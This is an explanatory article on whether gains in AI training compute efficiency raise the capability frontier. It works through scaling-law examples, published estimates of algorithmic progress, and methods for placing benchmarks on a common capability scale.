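# Do Gains in AI Training Efficiency Raise the Highest Capability AI Can Reach?

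## What is a compute-efficiency gain, and what is the capability frontier?

Developers improve artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly by using more computing power for training and by finding better training methods. A compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which a new method reduces the computing power needed to reach the same result as an older one. The capability frontier is the best performance that any AI system has reached at a given date. Forecasts of AI progress often treat a method that reaches an old result with one-tenth of the computing power as if it also gave the most advanced developers ten times more computing power. Researchers have measured compute-efficiency gains fairly often, but they have much less direct evidence about how these gains affect the frontier.

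### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer feeds the network text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and adjusts the parameters to make it better at predicting the next token. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP.

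In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and developers score it by its loss. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured on text kept out of training. A model that typically gives the right token one chance in ten has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. At one chance in eight, the loss is about 2.08. The model's perplexity is 10 in the first case and 8 in the second, and loss is also called log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of that number. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats loss and perplexity as equivalent measures. OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, scores its models on a fixed sample of its own computer code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain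 and Cunningham, 2026).

Pretraining loss describes only the raw model. Reinforcement learning, a later stage, uses rewards for successful outputs to train the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

Loss falls in a regular way as developers add compute, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for the fall. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published a widely used one in 2022:

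L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss and E is the irreducible loss, which the formula never goes below, however large the model and its training data become. The other two terms are the errors that come from a finite model and a finite amount of data, and the exponents α and β set how fast those errors shrink. If a developer always splits compute well between model size and data, the formula simplifies, and the loss above E shrinks as a power of compute, C. Suppose the exponent on C were 0.05. Ten times more compute would then remove about 11% of the loss above E, and the next tenfold increase would remove 11% of what was left. Because returns diminish so steeply, even a small fall in loss can be equivalent to a large increase in compute. A scaling law can also convert any improvement in loss into the amount of extra compute that would have produced it.

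### The capability frontier

Loss can be measured precisely, but few people care about it for its own sake. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, a hard metric such as loss on test data, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world. Performance improves smoothly with compute, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict.

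*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) defines frontier performance as that of the best-known model at a given time. Finding the best model requires a common scale, and a single benchmark, or standard test, covers too narrow a range. A bad model and a far worse one both score 0%, and within a few years or even months the best models all score near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a statistical model to place many benchmarks and AI models on one scale, even when two models never took the same test. The research group Epoch AI publishes a score of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the highest score to date can serve as a measure of the frontier. By that measure, the frontier began to advance almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

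The capability frontier is the highest score any model has reached, so it rises only when someone trains a model that beats all earlier ones. Reaching a lower score with less compute doesn't change it.

### Measuring a gain

If an old method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a given result and a new one needs 10^24 FLOP, the new method has a tenfold gain at fixed performance, meaning that it reaches the same result with a tenth of the compute.

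Researchers can also measure a gain by holding the compute budget fixed. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this measure the "compute-equivalent gain". The paper studies techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, and uses the measure as a common unit for improvements on very different tests. Suppose a model trained in the ordinary way with compute C performs better when a new technique is added. The researcher estimates the compute C′ that the ordinary method would need to match the improved performance, and the gain is C′/C. If the improved model does as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

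Davidson and colleagues could often establish only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and used about 20 times the training compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because many of the techniques help only with particular tasks. They also leave open how the gains change as training compute grows.

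Other authors use the same name for the gain at fixed performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), an innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a specific loss has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. The two usages can be related through G(p), the compute that the old method needs to reach performance p divided by the compute that the new method needs. The gain at fixed performance is G at the level the old method reached. The gain at fixed budget is G at the higher level the new method reaches with the old method's whole budget. The two gains are equal if G is the same at every level, but they can differ a lot if G varies with p.

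Effective compute is the actual compute of a training run multiplied by the efficiency gain over a stated reference method. In the example, a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute in units of the old method. This figure is meaningful only relative to the old method, and only if the gain is tenfold for a run of that size.

### Cheaper copies and better leaders

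With the tenfold gain in the example, a follower with a small budget can match the old result using 10^24 FLOP. A leader can instead train with the new method on the full 10^25 FLOP, and hope to do as well as the old method would have done with 10^26.

Pilz and colleagues call the follower's benefit the access effect and the leader's benefit the performance effect. In their model, performance p = f(b), where b is the compute budget and the function f represents the state of algorithms at a given time. Better algorithms replace f with a higher curve, so the same budget yields higher performance. On a graph of performance against spending, the access effect is the shift of the curve to the left and the performance effect is its shift upwards. The model also includes falling hardware prices, which let a dollar buy more operations each year. Together, the two trends cut the cost of training an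 image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues then consider three kinds of developer (a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual) whose budgets stay constant as training efficiency improves. The large investor is the first to reach a new capability. The company reaches it later and the individual later still, but by then the large investor has moved on to something better. Efficiency gains therefore spread existing capabilities to smaller developers while the large investor reaches new ones and keeps its lead. Pilz and colleagues give GPT-4, which they describe as the first training run above 10^25 FLOP, as an example of a large investor reaching new capabilities first.

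Even a large efficiency gain can do little to raise the best available performance on a task that has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so better algorithms can add almost nothing. Near a ceiling, the access effect continues at full strength while the performance effect fades, so followers catch up with the leaders.

Even away from any ceiling, the performance effect depends on the assumption that better algorithms raise performance at every budget, including the largest. The model does not specify how much they raise it. The paper's curves are conceptual, and its text says only that a gain which lets smaller developers catch up "often" improves the state of the art as well. If a follower repeats an old result with a tenth of the compute, G equals ten at that level of performance, but the leader needs to know G at a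 level nobody has yet reached. Using the tenfold figure there assumes that the gain does not shrink with scale.

### Where the usual figures come from

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did much to establish the practice of measuring algorithms by the compute they save. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. They ran public re-implementations of most of the networks and calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images per pass through the data and the number of passes needed to match AlexNet. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, with 22 times fewer passes and half the operations per pass. Efficiency had therefore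 doubled every 16 months. Over the same period, the original form of Moore's law would give an elevenfold gain from hardware.

The 44-fold figure depends somewhat on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes over the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the figure would have been 30-fold. Efficiency improved at a similar rate, doubling every 17 months, when measured against a higher target, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50. In machine translation, the compute needed for the same performance fell 61-fold in three years.

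Hernandez and Brown smoothed the training schedule of the newer networks, which had jumped in accuracy at fixed points. This often made the networks two to four times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's level, but it made no meaningful difference to their final accuracy. Another network, VGG-11, ended with higher accuracy than AlexNet but needed more compute than AlexNet to reach each level along the way. These are single cases in image recognition, so they cannot settle much about language models, but they show that needing less compute to reach a given accuracy does not always go with higher final accuracy.

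Hernandez and Brown also used efficiency savings to estimate progress at the frontier, in a part of the paper they label more speculative than the rest. The compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by a 25-fold efficiency gain at AlexNet's level over those years and got a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They thought the 25 was probably too low for the most advanced systems, because their method measures savings only after someone has first reached a given level, and so misses whatever AlexNet saved over its predecessors. They suggest that matching AlphaGo at Go by simply enlarging an earlier game-playing program might have taken 1,000 times more compute, or even more.

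For language models, the standard figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Retraining a decade of old models at many sizes would be very expensive, so they fitted a statistical model to existing results. They collected scores for more than 400 language models on three standard text datasets, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models, from 2012 to 2023, had all the data they needed, which were the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data.

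They then added the calendar to the scaling law. In place of N and D they put an effective model size and an effective amount of data:

N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. A token of training data in a 2020 model counts for more than a token in a 2015 model, and the rates α′ and β′ determine how much more. The fit finds the rates that best explain why newer models have a lower loss than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data. Because compute is roughly 6ND, the growth rates for model size and data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

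The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by cross-validation, which means fitting each version with some data left out and checking how well it predicts the missing data. Their main estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The 90% confidence interval in the published version is very wide, running from 2 to 22 months. Compute requirements would fall by a factor of 64 a year at the short end and about 1.5 at the long end.

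Ho and colleagues also estimate that, from 2014 to 2023, better pretraining methods improved performance as much as about 22,000 times more compute would have. They extrapolated this total from the median result across their versions of the formula, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every 7.5 months. Nine years contain a little over 14 such halvings, which multiply to a gain of about 22,000. They acknowledge that they did not observe a gain of that size, or even one of 10,000, anywhere in their data. They add that some innovations may help only large models, while others stop helping as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later found much smaller gains at small scales. Epoch AI's summary of the 2024 study also warns against using the fitted formula to predict what modern methods achieve on small budgets.

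The form of the equation matters as much as the width of the interval. The preferred formula assumes that a year of progress multiplies effective model size by the same factor for small and huge models. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the scaling exponents change over time, which would let gains grow or shrink with scale, and these predicted the data about as well. The eight-month figure is a reasonable average for the models in the sample, but the study gives little reason to think that the same rate holds at the frontier.

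### From multipliers to forecasts

The eight-month figure is widely cited. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives it as the rate of algorithmic progress in language modelling. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls the study behind it the canonical paper, but estimates that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. This estimate is higher partly because it includes gains made after pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses another method and finds rates that are higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

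Forecasters multiply such rates by the growth of physical compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies a four- to fivefold yearly increase in training compute by a threefold yearly gain in pretraining efficiency, and concludes that effective training compute is rising more than tenfold a year. Including improvements made after pretraining, it puts the rate above thirtyfold "in terms of the capabilities of the best models". It predicts that bigger and better training runs will bring new kinds of ability as well as higher scores on familiar tests.

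The same work compares GPT-2, from 2019, with GPT-4, from 2023. Physical compute grew about 10,000-fold between them, and four years of threefold annual efficiency gains multiply that by about 80, for a total near 800,000. The factor of 10,000 is an estimate of the operations computers carried out, whereas the factor of 80 applies a rate from older and mostly smaller models to a model larger than any of them. If gains shrink with scale, 80 is too high for GPT-4 and the forecast predicts new abilities too soon; if they grow with scale, 80 is too low. While physical compute is growing fast, such an error changes the dates in a forecast. If physical compute stopped growing and only software improved, the frontier could advance only through efficiency gains.

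## When does saving compute at an old level also raise the top level?

The answer depends on how quickly loss falls with compute under the old method and under the new one. Suppose that both methods follow simple scaling laws with the same irreducible loss E:

old method: L = E + A·C^(−a)

new method: L = E + B·C^(−b)

C is training compute. The loss above E is the excess loss, the only part that more compute can remove. A and B set the height of each curve, and the exponents a and b set how fast the excess loss falls as compute grows. A and B here are not the constants in Hoffmann's formula, which has separate terms for model size and data.

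### Deriving the two gains

Start with a run of the old method that uses compute C. Its excess loss is A·C^(−a). The new method matches it with some other amount of compute, C′, for which B·C′^(−b) = A·C^(−a). Solving for C′ gives (B/A)^(1/b) · C^(a/b). The gain at fixed performance is C/C′:

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1−a/b)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the gain in the same way, as a function of the old method's compute. The first factor is constant, while the second changes with scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, 1−a/b is positive and the saving grows with compute. If the exponents are equal, the second factor is always 1 and the saving is the same at every scale. If the new method has the smaller exponent, the saving shrinks as compute grows and eventually becomes a loss.

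For the gain at fixed budget, give the new method the whole of C. Its excess loss is then B·C^(−b). The old method would need compute C″ to match it, where A·C″^(−a) = B·C^(−b), so C″ = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a). Dividing by C gives the gain:

g(C) = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a−1)

The two formulas give g(C) = f(C)^(b/a), so at any given C, either both gains are above 1 or neither is. If a new method can match the best existing model with less compute than that model used, it will therefore beat that model when given the same amount of compute. But researchers usually measure savings at lower capability levels, and those savings don't guarantee a higher top level.

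On a graph of excess loss against compute with logarithmic axes, each method is a straight line sloping downwards, and the horizontal distance between the lines is the compute gain. That distance stays the same if the lines are parallel. If their slopes differ, the lines cross somewhere, and the new method is better on only one side of the crossing. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits such lines to several network designs and finds both patterns. One added component that uses little compute made the line steeper, while reusing the same parameters in several parts of the network multiplied the compute needed by a fixed factor at every scale.

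### Three worked cases

Let C be compute in units of 10^20 FLOP, let the old method's excess loss be C^(−0.10), and let the largest budget anyone has be 10^26 FLOP. The old method's excess loss is then 1 at 10^20 FLOP and about 0.251 at the largest budget. These values are fairly realistic. In small experiments, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, and 0.067 for the LSTM, an older design. Extending its Transformer curve to 10^20 FLOP gives an excess loss of about 1.2.

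The table gives both gains for three possible new methods. In the fixed-performance rows, the compute at the top of each column is the amount the old method used. In the fixed-budget rows, it is the amount available to the new method.

| Excess loss of the new method | Gain measured at | 10^20 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.794·C^(−0.10), parallel | fixed performance | 10 | 10 | 10 |
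| | fixed budget | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C^(−0.12), steeper | fixed performance | 1 | 4.6 | 10 |
| | fixed budget | 1 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 0.832·C^(−0.08), shallower | fixed performance | 10 | 1 | 0.32 |
| | fixed budget | 6.3 | 1 | 0.40 |

With the parallel curve, forecasters are right to assume, as they usually do, that a tenfold saving measured at 10^20 FLOP also holds at 10^26. At 10^26 FLOP, the new method does as well as the old one would with 10^27. But the improvement in loss shrinks from 0.21 at 10^20 FLOP to 0.05 at 10^26.

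The steeper curve gives no gain at 10^20 FLOP, and below that it is worse than the old one. To match an old run of 10^17 FLOP, the new method needs about three times as much compute, so a researcher with a small budget might well discard it. At the old frontier of 10^26 FLOP, the saving is tenfold, so a follower could match that result with 10^25 FLOP. A leader who spent 10^26 FLOP on the new method would do as well as the old method with 1.6 × 10^27, a sixteenfold gain. The leader gains more because the gap between the curves keeps widening beyond the old frontier. In this case, a forecaster who used the tenfold saving to estimate the leader's progress would underestimate it.

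The shallower curve could mislead forecasters. At 10^20 FLOP the new method saves a factor of ten, just as the parallel one does, so experiments at that performance level alone couldn't tell them apart. Applying the same tenfold saving at 10^26 FLOP would imply that the leader had an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP. But the new method would only match the old one run with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the leader would get worse performance by switching. Because the leader can keep the old method, the frontier would neither fall nor rise. Developers with budgets below 10^24 FLOP would still benefit, so the new method would produce only catch-up progress.

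Over such large ranges of compute, small differences in the exponent have large effects. The saving at 10^26 FLOP is tenfold if the steeper curve has an exponent of 0.12, but it would be 3.5-fold with 0.11 and 24-fold with 0.13. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates a scale-dependent gain with a method that saves a factor of two at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. If the old and new methods both followed power laws, the new exponent would have to be about 37% larger than the old one. That is close to the measured difference between the LSTM and the Transformer, although most other innovations in the same experiments barely changed the exponent.

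A steeper curve can also make progress appear to continue after people stop inventing new methods. Suppose the largest training budget grows fourfold a year and everyone already uses the steeper method. The saving at the frontier still rises by about 26% a year (4^(1/6) ≈ 1.26) when measured against the old method, but doesn't rise at all when measured against the method in use. For this reason, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that any rate of progress must be given with its reference method.

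### When the irreducible losses differ

The cases above assume that both methods approach the same floor, which is reasonable for two network designs that learn from the same plentiful text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats irreducible loss as a property of the text, the part that nobody could predict, and its fits gave values close to 1.9 for all the designs it studied. But the lowest loss a method can reach in practice may be higher than the irreducible loss, especially when data is scarce. In that case, a new method can change the floor.

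The first case is a new method with a lower floor. Its loss is E − 0.2 + C^(−0.10), the old curve moved down by 0.2. The gain at fixed budget is about 9 at 10^20 FLOP, 1,000 at 10^24 and 8 million at 10^26. At 10^27 FLOP the new method's loss falls below E, a level the old method could not reach with any amount of compute, so the gain is infinite or undefined. The new method's advantage in loss is 0.2 at every budget, and the gain grows only because extra compute helps the old method less and less. Davidson and colleagues similarly warn that, for the techniques in their survey, a very high compute-equivalent gain may mean that the technique is good, or only that more training compute hardly helps on that test.

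*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a practical example of a lower floor. It studies how best to train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute, which is becoming more relevant because compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text. The study compares methods by their floor, the loss they approach as models grow, instead of their loss at a set compute budget. Training several models independently and combining them led to a significantly lower floor than enlarging one model. With 200 million tokens of text, the best combination of techniques approached a loss that the baseline would need about five times as much text to match. The study reports this improvement as a saving in data. Below the old floor, it can't be expressed as a finite saving in compute, because no amount of compute would get the baseline to those losses on the same text.

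A higher floor has the opposite effect, lowering the ceiling even when the new method saves compute at low levels. Suppose the new method's loss is E + 0.1 + 0.7·C^(−0.10). At the level the old method reaches with 10^20 FLOP, the new one saves a factor of about 12, more than in any of the three worked cases. The two methods are equal at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP, the new method's loss is 0.276 above E, compared with 0.251 for the old one, and it can never come within 0.1 of E.

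Data filtering may save compute at an old level without raising the top level. Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and keep only the text that a filter rates as useful. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether this still helps when compute is plentiful. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the archive and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the sample. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for different lengths of time, repeating the text as often as necessary, and measured the average loss on three other collections of text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six on the smallest compute budgets and the best on the largest.

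The reversal required both a large model and long training. With a model of 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to beat four of the five filters. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process poor text without disturbing what it has learned from good text, and can extract some further information that a filter would discard. They found that even adding documents with the words in random order improved large models.

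They also estimated how much compute it would take to reach the reversal with a full archive of 240 trillion tokens. Comparing the unfiltered text with one common filter, they got about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the largest pretraining runs in the estimate they cite. If that is right, filtering still helps at today's frontier and will for some time. The estimate is uncertain because the largest sample in the experiments had 10 billion tokens, 1/24,000 of the full archive. The reversal may also not happen when models train on the same text more than about a hundred times.

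*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found a similar reversal in models that learn from images and text together. A standard filter that kept about 10% of the data helped models with small compute budgets but hurt those with large ones, which trained on each remaining example about 32 times. With ten times more data to start from, the reversal might have come at a much larger budget. So the budget at which a method starts to hurt depends on how much data a developer has as well as on the method.

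Reinforcement learning needs a different curve, because its results are often measured as a pass rate, the share of problems a model solves, which cannot exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study how the pass rate rises with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

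R₀ is the pass rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steep the rise is. A change that only halves C_mid saves half the compute at every level, so the gain is scale-invariant. But it can do very little for a leading developer. With R₀ = 0, R_max = 0.6 and s = 1, halving C_mid raises the pass rate from 0.30 to 0.40 for a developer whose compute budget equals the old C_mid, but only from 0.594 to 0.597 for one with a hundred times that budget.

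Khatri and colleagues found that a better way of running answer generation and training side by side let the model approach its ceiling with less compute, but hardly moved the ceiling. Calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. They also found that some methods that look better on small compute budgets do worse on large ones. Their ceilings apply to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. A larger model had a higher ceiling, so a developer near the limit of one model may still be able to make progress with another.

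### What must hold for a saving to raise the frontier

Let C* be the compute used to train the best existing model with the old method. A developer beats that model by training with the new method on more than C*/f(C*) compute. A saving measured at an older level leads to this result only if the gain persists at frontier compute, someone uses that much compute, data and hardware allow a run that large, and the lower loss brings the abilities people care about.

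The gain can change in size, but f must still be above 1 at C*. One measurement at a low level can't establish this, as the parallel and shallower curves show. Researchers need measurements at several scales, and even then they are extrapolating if none of the runs is close to the frontier. Some savings can't carry over to the top level at all. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that its developers trained on detailed explanations written by a larger model. They estimate that it roughly matched ChatGPT with a tenth of the training compute. But the technique requires a better model as a teacher, so it can't improve the best existing model.

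The second condition is about what developers choose to do. They may use the gain only to make cheaper copies, or spend a large budget on something other than the lowest possible loss. Mohri and colleagues note a trend towards training smaller models on more text than the standard scaling law recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Developers who do this give up some performance.

Data can limit the larger run even when compute does not. Pilz and colleagues say that their model of rising performance assumes enough training data. Under Hoffmann's scaling law, developers should increase model size and data in about equal proportion, so going from a copy at 10^25 FLOP to a full run at 10^26 FLOP takes roughly three times as many tokens. Under the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would train on 20 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.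 One widely used filtered dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens. Mohri and colleagues calculate that this is too little for such a model even if the developer repeats the text. A new method can ease the problem if it also helps the model learn more from each token.

Hardware matters because the gains in this section are measured in operations, not time or money. Pilz and colleagues point out that spreading a training run over more chips creates bottlenecks that leave some chips idle. If a new method halves the operations needed but also halves the share of time the chips are busy, the developer can do no more with the same chips in the same number of weeks.

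The scaling laws do not cover the last condition. With the parallel curve, a leader at 10^26 FLOP reduces the excess loss from 0.251 to 0.200. The resulting model predicts text better, but only tests on actual tasks can show whether it is also better at programming or mathematics.

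## Why can efficiency not be measured at levels older methods never reached?

To measure an efficiency gain at a fixed level of performance, researchers need two training runs that reached that level, one with the old method and one with the new. When a new model sets a record, no run with the old method has reached its level. To find out how much compute the old method would have needed, researchers must either extrapolate or pay for a run larger than the one that set the record.

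### The missing run

Suppose an LSTM, an older network design, needs ten times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^20 FLOP. If that ratio holds at every scale, an LSTM would need 10^27 FLOP to match a current Transformer trained with 10^26 FLOP. But in small experiments, the scaling exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. If those exponents hold at larger scales, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute requires a 24-fold increase in the LSTM's, and the LSTM would need about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The LSTM might also level off and never match the Transformer. Testing even the lowest estimate would take ten times the compute used to train the current Transformer.

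Any large gain creates the same difficulty. The run that set the record probably used about as much compute as anyone was willing to pay for, and the old method would reach only a lower level with that amount. To measure the gain, someone would have to run the old method with enough compute to match the record, and the larger the gain, the more compute that would take. Bigger budgets may make the comparison possible later, but by then the highest capability level will have risen.

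The estimate therefore depends heavily on the level researchers choose. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticizes Hernandez and Brown's method for image recognition on these grounds. If researchers choose an easy level, early models can reach it with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter less. If they choose a hard one, early models might need "arbitrary amounts of compute", so algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress. Estimates of the pace of progress can differ by a factor of about ten, depending on the benchmark and the level.

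### Extrapolating from published results

The cheapest substitute for the missing run is a formula fitted to existing models. Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted one that predicts the loss of a model of any size from any year, including models that nobody trained. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula wrongly assumes all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. Some are ahead of others, and a developer's algorithms probably influence how much compute and data it chooses to use.

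Whitfill simplifies the problem by considering only the amount of training data. In the fitted formula, β measures how much the loss falls as data increases, and β_year measures how much it falls each year. The yearly rate of progress is β_year/β. Suppose developers with better algorithms use less data, because they can release the leading model without using more. Models trained on little data will then do nearly as well as models trained on a lot, so the fit will underestimate the effect of data. This makes β too low and the estimated rate of progress too high. If the developers with the best algorithms also have the most data, the fit will attribute gains from algorithms to data, making β too high and the estimated rate too low.

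To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fit gave 93% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much algorithms are assumed to vary between developers.

Some evidence suggests that the real estimates are too high. Experiments that keep the algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, while the fit to published models gave about 0.04. If selection bias explained the whole difference, the estimated rate of progress would be about nine times too high. If the same correction applied to model size, a halving time of eight months would become six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the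 scale of the models in their sample.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Loss is also hard to compare across companies. Developers rarely publish it, as Kaplan notes, so outside researchers mostly work with benchmark scores. The original method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

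score = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(S − T)))

S is the model's capability, T is the benchmark's difficulty, and r sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Much weaker models score close to 0% and much stronger ones close to 100%.

Overlapping tests put the models on a common scale. Take two benchmarks with r = 1, an easy one with difficulty 0 and a harder one of unknown difficulty. If a model scores 73% on the easy benchmark, its capability is 1. If it then scores 27% on the harder one, that benchmark's difficulty is 2. A second model that scores 50% on the harder benchmark has a capability of 2, even though it never took the easy one. In practice, a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the curves fit the known scores as well as possible.

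The researchers fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The public index uses a different numerical scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch to a Bayesian model in November 2026, intended to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

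A single capability score leaves out some real differences between models. Several Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability, and worse on one that uses images. The distances between models also depend on the assumed curve. Another curve could rank the models in almost the same order but space them differently, which matters when researchers use the distances to estimate how much compute an old method would have needed.

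### From capability scores to a yearly gain

To separate the effect of compute from the effect of better software, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a second formula:

S = k · ln C + b

C is training compute, k is the effect of compute on capability, and b is software quality. The researchers estimated k within families of models that share algorithms and data. This avoids much of the problem Whitfill describes, because differences within a family can't come from better algorithms.

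They had enough data for only three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among models that had set records, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take about six times as much of it (e^(0.297/0.168)). Their central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year.

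The range runs from 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. The slope from LLaMA 2 gives a gain of about 4 a year, and the slope from LLaMA 3.1 gives about 20. The researchers are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also estimated k from all models at once, which gave a gain of only 2.7. They consider this figure too low because later models tended to have both more compute and better software, so the estimate attributed some of the software's effect to compute.

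The formula's estimates become more uncertain as the gap grows. GPT-5 scores 1.05 units higher than the original GPT-4. To close that gap, GPT-4's methods would have needed about 190 times more compute using LLaMA 2's slope, or about 6,300 times more using LLaMA 3.1's. GPT-4 already used more than 10^25 FLOP, so these estimates imply runs of at least 2 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^28 FLOP. Neither run exists, so the estimates can't be checked.

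The formula also assumes that better software changes only b, which makes the old and new lines parallel and the gain the same at every scale. The researchers note that progress could change k instead, in which case compute requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. They didn't have enough frontier models at very different amounts of compute to test this. The sixfold estimate can't be used to test whether gains persist at the frontier, because the method assumes that they do.

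### How fast followers catch up

When a later model reaches the same level as an earlier one, researchers can compare the two training runs directly. They only need to know which models have reached that level, not how far apart two levels are. MIRI's December 2025 analysis does this with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, it takes the first model to reach that score and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before it. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

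The rates ranged from about 2 at one level to about 30,000 at another, with a median of 16. An average of the slopes, weighted by judgement, gave 57, which the analysis rounds to 60. After considering other evidence, the author expected a rate of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% chance of it being between 2 and 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a similar calculation in an appendix, with results from 2 to 400 and a median of about 10, but treats it as less reliable than the main estimate.

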